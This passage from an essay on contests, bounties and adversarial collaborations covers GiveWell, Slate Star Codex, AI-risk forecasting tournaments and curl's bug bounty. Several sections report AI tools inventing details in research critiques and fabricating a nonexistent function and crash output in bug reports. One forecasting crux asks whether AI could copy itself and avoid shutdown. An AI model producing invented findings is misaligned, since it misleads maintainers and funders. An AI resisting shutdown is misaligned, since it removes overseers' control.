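GiveWell ran a much narrower contest that autumn. Entrants had to criticise its cost-effectiveness analyses and propose a change that could make a material difference to the result. Isabel Arjmand, who worked on the contest, said GiveWell wanted critiques that were fairly easy to evaluate and likely to change its upcoming decisions.

GiveWell paid $20,000 to each of two winners, $5,000 to each of eight others, and $500 to everyone else who met the requirements. The small payments are a cheap way to make entry less risky. In the crowdsearch example, a search costs $500, so a guaranteed $500 would cover it. Guaranteed payments only work if someone checks that each entry is a real attempt, which GiveWell could do because it asked for something specific.

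One researcher read all 49 entries and listed 100 suggestions, with a priority for each and a note on whether GiveWell would investigate it. Any sponsor could keep such a list, and it records what a contest achieved better than a list of winners does. The entry by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, on chlorinating drinking water, was likely to change the estimate for one programme by very roughly 5% to 10%. Noah Haber's entry showed that a funder who ranks programmes by their estimated value will tend to favour the uncertain ones, because a chance overestimate can put a mediocre programme at the top. GiveWell already knew about that problem but had never fully dealt with it. It expected the contest to shift some money between programmes, but not to add or remove a recommended charity.

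Some entrants wasted effort on problems GiveWell already knew about. Several noticed an oddity in how it calculated malaria deaths, which GiveWell had fixed internally months earlier but not published. Others misread its spreadsheets and proposed changes close to what it was already doing. A sponsor should publish a list of known errors before a contest opens, just as it should give one to an expert it hires.

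Even small corrections can pay for a contest this size. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that an organisation granting tens of millions of dollars gains from even a fraction of a percent more efficiency. GiveWell made about $340 million of grants in 2024. The contest's prizes, including the $20,000 for the work on deworming, came to $119,500, or 0.035% of that, though staff time would add to the cost.

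GiveWell's own staff seem to have found more than the contest entrants did. In 2023 they red-teamed its top charities and identified four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, the review led to about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and stopped about $20 million that it would have. Most of the change came from comparing several sources of data on disease instead of relying on one. The contest and the staff review aren't quite a fair comparison, because the staff had internal data, more time and a wider brief, and they chose their targets after the contest. Still, the results suggest that a sponsor should not expect outsiders with a published spreadsheet to find what staff with full access can.

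AI systems can now produce some of the critiques a contest would. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial of mid-2025 models that took about 75 minutes of staff time per topic. About 85% of the critiques were unlikely to matter or rested on misunderstandings, and some contained invented details. On water chlorination, the AI produced about 15 critiques. Staff thought four were worth considering, including one that was new to them, and expected none to have a major effect. The human contest entry on the same subject had done better, but it cost $20,000. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of critiques were relevant, and the models have improved since. As with a bounty, the sponsor should run such systems before opening the contest and add what they find to the published list of known errors.

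### Whether sponsors reward critics who think like them

People often complain that these contests reward critics who share the sponsor's outlook and disagree only about details. Zvi Mowshowitz made an early version of this complaint in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which examined the announcement's guidance on what the judges would and wouldn't reward. The judges gave the essay $1,000, although many of them disagreed with its claims.

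The philosopher David Thorstad made the same criticism of Open Philanthropy. He argued that foundations running a scientific prize usually put only one or two of their own people on the panel and fill the rest with respected outside experts. He thought a panel drawn from one like-minded group was more likely to confirm the group's views than to correct them. These foundations, he said, also usually allow at least six months and welcome full-length research. Open Philanthropy had allowed less than three months from its formal announcement and warned that it would struggle with essays over 5,000 words.

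Schukraft replied that he shared the worry about groupthink and that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges. But it wanted entries that would change its own thinking, and outsiders would find it hard to judge which entries would do that. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview. He also admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview, because they were less used to that style of argument.

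The reply is sound but incomplete. A funder paying to have its mind changed has to report for itself whether that happened. The crude version of the complaint also doesn't fit the winners, who were more sceptical about AI risk than Open Philanthropy was. Some readers even worried that the funder was losing interest in the problem. But several winners argued in the funder's own terms, with explicit probabilities and comparisons to past cases, and the scoring favoured this. A critic who thinks it is meaningless to put a probability on AGI by 2043 would have had trouble scoring well on changing a judge's estimate.

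Radical critics may also do badly because it is hard to fit both a new foundation and its practical consequences into one essay. One judge in the criticism contest suspected that the more an entry questioned the movement's foundations, the less clear its practical recommendations were. A sponsor that wants usable suggestions will therefore favour moderate critics even if it judges fairly.

Judges can pass over a critique that later proves important. One essay in the criticism contest warned that effective altruism depended too heavily on very rich donors, chiefly Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and had failed to recognise its own conflicts of interest. It won nothing, though one of the judges later listed it among the entries that deserved attention. Under the announcement of the winners, a reader wished that somebody had examined where Bankman-Fried's money came from. Weeks later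 FTX collapsed. The essay had not predicted fraud, but the dependence on one donor that it questioned proved far more important than most of the points that won money.

The Future Fund's plan to let outside forecasters overrule its own judges partly answered the complaint. A sponsor could go further by letting an outside panel award a fixed share of the money, perhaps a quarter, to entries the sponsor had passed over, and by publishing a reply to each. Schukraft had a different remedy. He told Thorstad that the contest was only one of the ways he was testing the funder's views, and that he was also working on an adversarial collaboration with people who disagreed about AI risk.

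## Having opponents investigate together

In an adversarial collaboration, a critic and the author they disagree with agree on a test, run it together and publish what they find. Entrants in a prize contest instead work separately from the author they criticise, and a judge decides how good each argument is. Adversarial collaboration suits a sponsor who wants to know why two competent advisers have reached opposite answers, but it is a poor way to find errors scattered through a long report.

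### How the procedure works

Suppose a critic disputes the invented forecast from earlier sections. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2029, and the critic thinks there is a 6% chance.

The sponsor needs two people who will work with each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. One of the scholars' most common pieces of advice was to choose an opponent who is curious and respectful. That rules out the most stubborn defenders of a view, who may be the people the sponsor most wants to test. Isch and colleagues suggest inviting one of the stubborn defender's more peripheral collaborators instead.

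The pair then restate their disagreement in terms that both accept, for example by splitting the forecast into two steps.

| Claim | Forecaster | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 2,000-hour tasks by the end of 2029 | 75% | 60% |
| If so, it can also do AI research without people | 80% | 10% |
| Both | 60% | 6% |

If the critic accepted the forecaster's figure for 2,000-hour tasks, the critic's final answer would rise only from 6% to 7.5%. Accepting the forecaster's other figure would raise it to 48%. So more evidence on how fast AI's abilities are growing would hardly narrow the gap between their answers. The pair should look for a test of whether AI that can do very long tasks still needs people to choose what to work on.

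Before running the test, each opponent writes down what they expect and how much each possible result would change their mind. They may still not change their mind as much as they said they would. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman described a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. The result came out as he had predicted, and within minutes she had found an explanation that saved the theory. When she tested his theory in the same way, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people can explain a surprise much more cleverly than they can anticipate it. His protocol requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and lets each propose a further experiment.

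A neutral arbiter whom both sides trust settles disputes about study design and keeps the records. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they also chase people who miss deadlines and sometimes move quarrelling collaborators into separate email threads. One arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

The participants can publish one conclusion or several. The Alignment Forum's *Adversarial collaboration dispute protocol* describes a joint paper in which the arbiter writes some sections and each opponent gives their own interpretation of the results. Separate interpretations are usually better for strategy analysis, because a sponsor who demands a single conclusion may get one that neither side believes.

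### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey and reported that Americans' happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, and collected about 1.7 million reports of how they felt.

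In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth and Kahneman looked for an explanation that fitted both results, with their co-author, the psychologist Barbara Mellers, as facilitator. They first agreed that the phone prompts were the better measure and that the flattening in the Gallup data was real, so it ought to appear somewhere in Killingsworth's data too. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority. To test this, they adjusted the older study's income threshold for inflation, to about $100,000, and measured how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income on either side of it.

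They did this at several points between the least happy people and the happiest. At the 15th percentile, where a person is less happy than 85% of people with similar incomes, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile it fell only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, the slope increased.

Each side had made a mistake. Gallup had asked yes-or-no questions, and people with high incomes gave 89% of the possible happy answers. The questions could identify unhappy people but not separate the happy from the very happy, so Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the flat line at the bottom and the steepening line at the top cancelled out. The explanation came from asking how both results could be right. Someone checking either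 paper for a bounty could have read it through without finding a wrong number.

These effects are all small. Typical happiness at a household income of $250,000 was about five points higher on a 100-point scale than at $15,000.

The paper, subtitled "A conflict resolved", did end the dispute between its authors, but outsiders still objected to it. Arslan (2024), who had helped to start ERROR that year, pointed out in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that the three had assumed the $100,000 threshold instead of estimating it, and had fitted two lines that need not meet, which implies that unhappy people suddenly become happier at $100,000. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve, and any flattening seemed to begin only above $200,000, where there are few data. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions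 underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, objected that the three had written as if income relieves suffering, which takes stronger assumptions than they had justified.

Arslan called the new account conciliatory but only weakly linked to the statistical evidence. Two opponents have little reason to attack an account that makes each of them partly right, so a sponsor should let outside checkers examine their joint result before relying on it.

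### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene advocates, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central role. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain.

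The Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reports an experiment with 256 participants. Supporters of both theories and the neutral consortium agreed on the experiment, the predictions and how they would interpret the results, and registered all of this in advance. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in some patients, electrodes that surgeons had already implanted.

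| Theory | What its supporters predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | A burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appears and another when it disappears | Generally no burst when the image disappeared, and little trace at the front of some features that people saw |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain that lasts as long as the image, with areas there staying in step | Activity that lasted, but areas that did not stay in step |

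Both theories also got some predictions right, and neither side gave up. In 2023, after the first results came out, the argument outside the project grew worse, and more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes this as a particularly low point and mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness. A contest between two theories shows little about the other 20, and a sponsor who pairs the loudest optimist about AI with the loudest pessimist also risks learning little about other views.

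One participant, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, did concede a bet. In 1998, before he backed integrated information theory, he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* describes how the Cogitate results helped to settle the bet. Koch gave Chalmers the wine he owed but continued to support the theory. A bet is harder to explain away than an experiment because it has a date and a fixed question.

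Kahneman thinks the best result may be for both sides to be wrong, since neither is likely to concede and exposing a theory's weak points is useful. That is reasonable in science, where researchers can try again. But the project took about seven years from the first meeting to publication, and few people who commission AI strategy analysis can wait that long. The income study is the better model for them because it mostly used existing data.

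### Contests for pairs of opponents

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, combined adversarial collaboration with prizes. In *Call For Adversarial Collaborations* (2018), he asked readers who disagreed about a controversial question to pair up and write one essay with a shared conclusion, even if that conclusion was that there wasn't enough evidence. He offered $1,000 for the best essay.

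Fifteen teams signed up. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 106.5* (2018) that only two had submitted anything by the deadline. He gave everyone another month and ended up with four essays. In 2019, 30 teams signed up and eight finished. About 27% finished each year.

Many pairs probably failed because the work was long and the pay was low. One 2018 winner advised setting aside 50 to 100 hours. Each member of the winning team in 2019 received $650, which is $6.50 to $13 an hour for that much work, and most finishers got nothing. If one partner lost interest, the other's work was wasted too. Teams were also hard to form, because people would rather propose a topic than accept someone else's. As an experiment, Alexander announced in *Adversarial Collaboration Update* (2019) that only readers with usernames starting with A through M could propose topics for the rest of the sign-up period.

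The finished essays had problems that matter more for AI strategy analysis. Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest Results* reported that almost nobody had changed their mind on the overall question, though almost everyone had moderated their view a little. Two writers who disagreed about whether Islam is compatible with liberal democracy described the institutions of six Muslim countries. Alexander suspected they had avoided their real disagreement by drifting to a question they could agree on.

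A pair writing about compulsory vaccination produced an essay that firmly rejected the idea that vaccines raise the risk of disease. Alexander was delighted until he learned that the sceptic still wasn't convinced. The sceptic had accepted at the outset that the burden of proof was his, and approved the text because he hadn't met it. Readers couldn't have known this from the essay. The sceptic's opponent, Mark Webb, later recommended that each side state in advance what would make them concede, and that a moderator reject unrealistic conditions, such as a demand for 1,000 years of clinical trials.

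The opposite problem arose in 2019, when an essay on eating meat came out largely in favour of vegetarianism. Some readers wondered whether the meat-eater had been persuaded or had slacked off, though he had explained in a comment what convinced him. A sponsor can prevent both kinds of confusion by publishing each participant's private estimates from before and after the project alongside the joint text.

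Alexander dropped the format after 2019, partly because so many people had done work that came to nothing. He thought the collaborations did best on narrow factual questions. The 2019 winners asked whether eating fewer calories slows ageing, while the pairs who took on abortion and circumcision found that people's disagreements were mostly moral and couldn't be settled by health statistics.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

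In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, ran a much larger attempt to get opponents to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute $75,000 for the tournament.

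Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, good explanations and persuasion. For events as distant as 2100, they also rewarded people for predicting what others would say, since nobody could yet score the forecasts.

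Four months of argument hardly moved the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, while the median superforecaster saw a 9% chance. The gap was widest for AI. Experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

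By September 2025 many of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, so the institute checked the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to the benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve, and experts about 25%. Superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but it happened in July 2025.

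This should make a sponsor warier of the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the best short-term forecasters did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risk.

### Where sceptics and worriers about AI part ways

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to find out what was driving the disagreement measured in the tournament. It involved 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Dylan Matthews reported that the median expert spent 31 hours reading and debating with moderators, and the median superforecaster spent 80.

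The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives each group's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100. The participants also estimated the chance that AI will do severe harm within 1,000 years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

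| Group | Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | Severe harm within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 30% |

At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still well over 100 times the sceptics'. But the last column shows that many sceptics took the danger seriously over a longer period, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also points out. Much of the dispute is about whether the danger will arrive this century, so a reader who saw only the estimates for 2100 would think that one side considered AI dangerous and the other considered it safe.

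The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They wanted questions that events would settle by 2030. For each one, they estimated the risk if the answer were yes and the risk if it were no. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 20% and would raise it to 25% if the answer were yes has to lower it if the answer were no.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20.

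The institute considered several explanations for why the gap persisted. It found little sign that the participants had failed to engage with each other's arguments, and differences in what they expected by 2030 explained only a small part of the gap. Differences in longer-term expectations mattered more. The sceptics thought that very powerful AI would take longer to arrive and that people would have time to adapt. The groups also seemed to disagree about what counts as evidence. The sceptics gave great weight to how rarely anything like extinction happens and thought the burden of proof lay with those predicting it, while the concerned group was more willing to rely on arguments about an unprecedented technology.

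A bounty is unlikely to produce a finding like this. Checkers could win money by showing that a premise in the concerned group's or the sceptics' argument was wrong, but they wouldn't learn that the two sides would still disagree after almost any discovery made in the next few years. A funder who knows this can stop commissioning short-term forecasts in the hope of settling the question, and choose projects that make sense under both views.

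The study was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the figures don't show what experts in general think. They also date from 2023, before it was clear how badly the tournament's sceptics had underestimated AI. A sponsor could ask the same 22 people the same questions again for very little money. If the sceptics have barely changed their views, their doubts probably never depended much on how fast AI was improving.

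### If nobody changes their mind

The obvious objection is that the method takes a lot of work and does little to persuade anyone. Kahneman, who did more than anyone to promote it, believed that people almost never change their minds about anything that matters. After the studies behind a chapter of his book failed to replicate, he retracted the chapter, but noticed that his view of how the mind works had not changed.

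The survey by Isch and colleagues partly supports him. About 34% of participants reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark reply that collaborations shouldn't be judged by whether they pick a winner, because many theories hold in some conditions and fail in others. A collaboration usually gives a better idea of which conditions those are. Opponents also make each other justify choices that either would otherwise have made without thinking. One arbiter saw that each team, left alone, would have designed a different study and reached a confident conclusion that contradicted the other's. This scrutiny is worth paying for in strategy analysis, where unsupported modelling choices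 cause so much trouble.

The evidence comes from people who like the method. Everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Tetlock also co-wrote the AI risk study. The claim that these projects produce better research rests on the participants' opinions of their own work.

A stronger reply is that changing the participants' minds matters less than changing the sponsor's. Several readers of the essay on eating meat told Alexander they had changed what they ate (*2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners*, 2020). A funder who has not spent a career defending one theory can also act on a joint result that neither author finds decisive.

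### What it costs

Gary Klein, a psychologist, admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted, and the two needed six or seven years to agree on when people should trust it. If the 22 participants in the AI risk study were split evenly between the two sides and each worked the median hours for their side, they spent about 1,200 hours on it. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $120,000, not counting the institute's own staff. That would use up most of the $150,000 ceiling in the invented forecast.

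A sponsor with one disputed premise can run a smaller version. Two people working 75 hours each, with an arbiter working 50, would cost $20,000 at the same rate. That could pay for a new analysis of existing data, but not a new experiment. The sponsor should pay by the hour or by stages, since Alexander's prizes left so many people with nothing. The first payment should be due when the pair hand over an agreed account of where they disagree, so that the sponsor has it even if they later stop working together.

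## Judging submissions and coping with their number

An open bounty or contest can bring in hundreds of submissions, whereas an adversarial collaboration gives the sponsor one document to read. Somebody has to check each submission before the sponsor knows whether it deserves any money, and this checking can easily cost more than the rewards.

### What each valid report costs

If triage takes two hours per report and 15% of reports are valid, the sponsor spends 2 / 0.15 ≈ 13 hours on triage for each valid report. If only 5% are valid, it spends 2 / 0.05 = 40 hours. At $100 an hour, triage costs about $1,300 or $4,000 per valid report, before any payment to the checker. The hypothetical funder who set aside $20,000 for triage could read 100 reports, and would learn of 15 errors if 15% were valid and five if 5% were.

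Two hours may be too low. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data, whose founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports for years. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that each one took up three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in all.

AI has made reports much cheaper to write than to check. Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

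### What happened to curl's bounty

| Period | Top reward | Reports | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | $10,000 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | $10,000 | Two to four a week | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | None | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| November 2026, one batch from Anthropic | None | 45 in one email | 11% |

Curl's bounty opened in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to Stenberg. In 2025 many people began asking a chatbot to find a flaw in curl and submitting the answer unchecked. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a report that attributed a crash to a function that did not exist and included made-up crash output.

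Stenberg tried several remedies. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. He decided against an entry fee because collecting money from many countries is a lot of work and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

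In March reports began arriving faster than ever, but most were now good. By April Stenberg no longer considered junk a problem (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). The good reports were harder to cope with, because the team has to investigate each one properly, fix every confirmed flaw and publish a notice about it. In May he was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The team accepted no reports in July. In October, during a week with about ten new reports a day, it decided to move minor ones to a public list where outsiders could help, which Stenberg called a survival strategy (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

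Almost all of these flaws were minor, but in September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw curl had rated "high" since October 2023, and Tong reported it without any bounty. curl then joined Anthropic's free scanning service and received the 45 findings in the table. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counted five real security flaws, 36 ordinary bugs, three findings that were not bugs, and one whose proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. By 5 December another 25 findings had arrived, and Stenberg wrote in his newsletter that the team would not look at them until after its next release.

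We can't conclude that ending payment got rid of the junk, because too many other things changed. When a reader asked what he had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered that the curl team had changed nothing and the tools had changed. The team had also moved its reporting form to another site in February and back in March. Payment can't fully explain the junk of 2025 either, because other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise. By November, curl had also tightened its definition of a security flaw, which lowers the last percentage in the table.

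The curl case shows that a famous project can get good reports for free once AI makes searching easy. But nobody can count the flaws curl missed because skilled people stopped looking. Stenberg expected to lose some skilled hunters, and Google's results suggest that the best hunters respond most to pay.

### Rules against junk reports

The companies that host bounties have added their own rules, which *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* catalogues.

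| Rule | Example | Who it may wrongly keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | Cantina keeps the money for spam and returns it for honest mistakes | People with little cash or no bank account |
| Cap for newcomers | Immunefi allows one report a day until the first paid one | A newcomer with several real finds |
| Track-record score | Code4rena sets stricter limits for people with few valid reports | Outsiders |
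| Required demonstration | GitHub has insisted on a working one since May 2026 | People whose finding is real but hard to demonstrate |
| Permanent ban | Bugcrowd bans people who submit in bulk and hope for a payout | Few people, if the platform applies it carefully |

A deposit deters spam because it costs a spammer far more than an honest checker. Suppose a junk report has a 1% chance of winning $1,000 by luck. Sending it is worth $10 on average, so it makes sense to send hundreds. If the sponsor requires a $100 deposit and keeps it when a report is junk, the sender loses about $89 per report on average. An honest checker whose report fails gets the deposit back, unless the sponsor mistakes it for spam. Ethereum, a blockchain network, charges a fee that it never refunds, even for a valid report. That would be a bad rule for strategy analysis, where a careful critic often can't be sure that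 the judge will agree.

Track-record scores would be even worse. Thomas Herndon was a student with no record of finding errors when he asked for Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, and a sponsor who admitted only proven checkers would have turned him away. Limiting the number of submissions per person would work better. If each person can submit only three criticisms, they have to choose their best ones, and the sponsor knows the most it could have to review from each entrant.

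### When strict rules cost more than they save

Haruki Oyama and colleagues, who wrote *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, also built a model of what such rules cost the company. Skilled researchers and criminal attackers race to find the same severe flaws. A researcher takes part only if the expected payoff covers the burden of the rules, so the number of researchers, n, settles where

payoff(n) = burden.

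The payoff falls as more researchers join, because they compete for the same rewards. Stricter rules therefore leave fewer researchers. The attackers never submit a report, so the rules don't affect them. The company's total cost is

damage from attacks + bounties paid + β × E,

where E is the researchers' total search effort and β is the triage cost that each unit of effort creates.

In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of researchers from about 26 to 9 and their total effort from 9.25 to 3.68. If triage were free, the company would be 1.18 units worse off, because attackers would reach more flaws first. The rules also save β × (9.25 − 3.68) in triage. The two effects balance when

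β = 1.18 / 5.57 ≈ 0.21.

The rules hurt the company below that value and help it above. The threshold rises with the harm from a missed flaw. It rose to 0.85 when Oyama and colleagues raised the damage per attack from 30 to 100, so companies with the most to lose should be slowest to adopt strict rules. The platform may not notice when the rules hurt the company, since each remaining researcher faces fewer rivals and wins more often.

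β is measured in the model's own units, so nobody can look up a company's β and compare it with 0.21. The model also leaves out junk reports, which the rules are meant to stop, so it probably makes the rules look worse than they are. At the model's main settings, a company that can freely change its bounty gains nothing from strict rules, because it can get fewer reports by offering less money.

Strategy analysis has no attackers waiting to exploit a wrong forecast, so the sponsor loses only if the error stays hidden and somebody acts on it. This makes the calculation easier. Suppose the hypothetical funder expects 200 reports, and a strict rule would cut them to 50. At two hours of review per report and $100 per hour, the rule saves 150 × 2 × $100 = $30,000. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a decisive flaw exists, and that finding it is worth $1.5 million. If the rule lowers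 the chance of finding an existing flaw by 20 percentage points, its expected cost is 0.10 × 0.20 × $1,500,000 = $30,000, which cancels the savings. A rule that drives away one or two of the few people able to find the flaw could easily lower the chance by that much.

The funder should therefore look for a rule that costs a skilled checker almost nothing. Asking for a demonstration comes closest.

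### A demonstration for an argument

In software, a demonstration is a small program that triggers the flaw. Tong's report on curl included one, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. The equivalent for a forecast is to name the key premise that fails, give the evidence, and recompute the conclusion.

A complete report on the invented forecast could be as short as the rest of this paragraph. The forecast assumes that AI succeeds half the time on 20-hour tasks at the end of 2026. The source it relies on counted some tasks twice, and the right figure is 10 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours then takes 7.6 doublings instead of 6.6, or 38 months instead of 33. The date moves from October 2029 to March 2030, so the funder should choose training over preparedness.

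A checker who thinks a premise is unsupported, but not necessarily false, can recompute the conclusion using an alternative that fits the evidence equally well. For example, if the doubling time could be anywhere from four to seven months, the forecast date could fall anywhere from March 2029 to November 2030, and the funder can no longer rely on that forecast. The sponsor can help by publishing the forecast as a spreadsheet, so checkers can change one number and see the new date.

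Staff should rerun each submitted recalculation themselves, since curl has received an invented demonstration. They should not expect requiring a recalculation to deter many people. Stenberg writes that producing a demonstration, once one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work, now takes a prompt or two. The requirement still shortens triage, because checking a recalculation takes minutes. He also wants reporters to open with a short explanation in their own words, because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and anyone who can't explain the problem in a few sentences hasn't understood it.

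Some sound criticism has no number to recompute, such as the objection that a forecast ignores how governments might react. Software bounties have a similar problem. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys to several bounty programmes, which closed the reports without payment because GitGuardian hadn't proved that the keys worked. It could only have done so by breaking in. The sponsor of a strategy bounty could let critics who have no number to recompute explain in 200 words which decision would change and why, and judge those entries in the open category.

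### Who should decide

An author who judges criticism of their own work has two reasons to reject it, since accepting it would lose them money and hurt their pride. The checker is biased toward acceptance, and Stenberg observes that someone who has spent days on a finding badly wants the team to call it a security flaw.

The sponsor's financial incentive to reject submissions is the easier problem to solve. For years a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid curl's rewards while the curl team decided which reports were valid, so the team saved nothing by rejecting one. A sponsor without such a partner could promise to donate any unclaimed prize money to charity, so that it gives up the money either way. Neither arrangement removes pride, and Stenberg admits that he takes criticism of curl personally.

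The sponsor's staff can judge submissions reasonably well if the sponsor didn't write the analysis. A funder's staff, for example, know which decision depends on the analysis, so they can tell a serious error from a trivial one faster than an outsider can. But they become poor judges once the funder has publicly committed to the conclusion.

Independent judges have less reason to defend the analysis, but they have to learn the subject, and they would waste most of their time if they read every submission. It is cheaper for staff to do the triage and for the judges to read only the reports that claim a serious error, plus a random sample of those that staff rejected. If the judges read 20 rejected reports and would have accepted none of them, the sponsor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the rejections are wrong (because 0.86 to the 20th power is about 0.05). At two hours per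 report, that check costs $4,000.

A right of appeal costs even less, because few people use it. In February 2026 someone appealed to MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the public catalogue of software flaws, because curl had refused to list a bug as a security flaw. Stenberg complains that MITRE asked the team three times to explain its decision, and that he linked to the same public discussion each time. MITRE agreed with curl on 24 June, more than four months after the appeal. A funder may have spent its money by then, so an appeal on a strategy report needs to be decided within perhaps two weeks.

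A right of appeal can discourage a sponsor from dismissing valid submissions, even if some appeals fail. The overloaded curl team discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, but decided against it because anyone could appeal, and MITRE would then list the real ones.

Every programme should publish the reasons for its decisions, which is the easiest safeguard to provide. curl publishes the reports it rejects, along with the discussion. Under its new system, which Stenberg (2026) describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*, anyone can object to a rating, and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. If a bounty on a strategy report worked the same way, readers could check whether the author had dismissed a good objection. Critics should be able to stay anonymous, because in a small field the author may later review their grant applications.

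For a bounty of a few thousand dollars, the sponsor probably only needs to publish the reasons for its decisions and name one outsider to hear appeals. If a serious error would pay $20,000 or more, the sponsor should let outside judges make the final decision.

### The Rootclaim debate

The best-known test of outside judges on a disputed question was a debate about the origin of COVID-19. Rootclaim, a company founded by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates how likely competing explanations are by combining the strength of each piece of evidence. It had concluded that the virus most probably came from a laboratory, and it offered to bet $100,000 on this in a debate. Peter Miller, who had studied the question on his own, accepted and staked the same amount.

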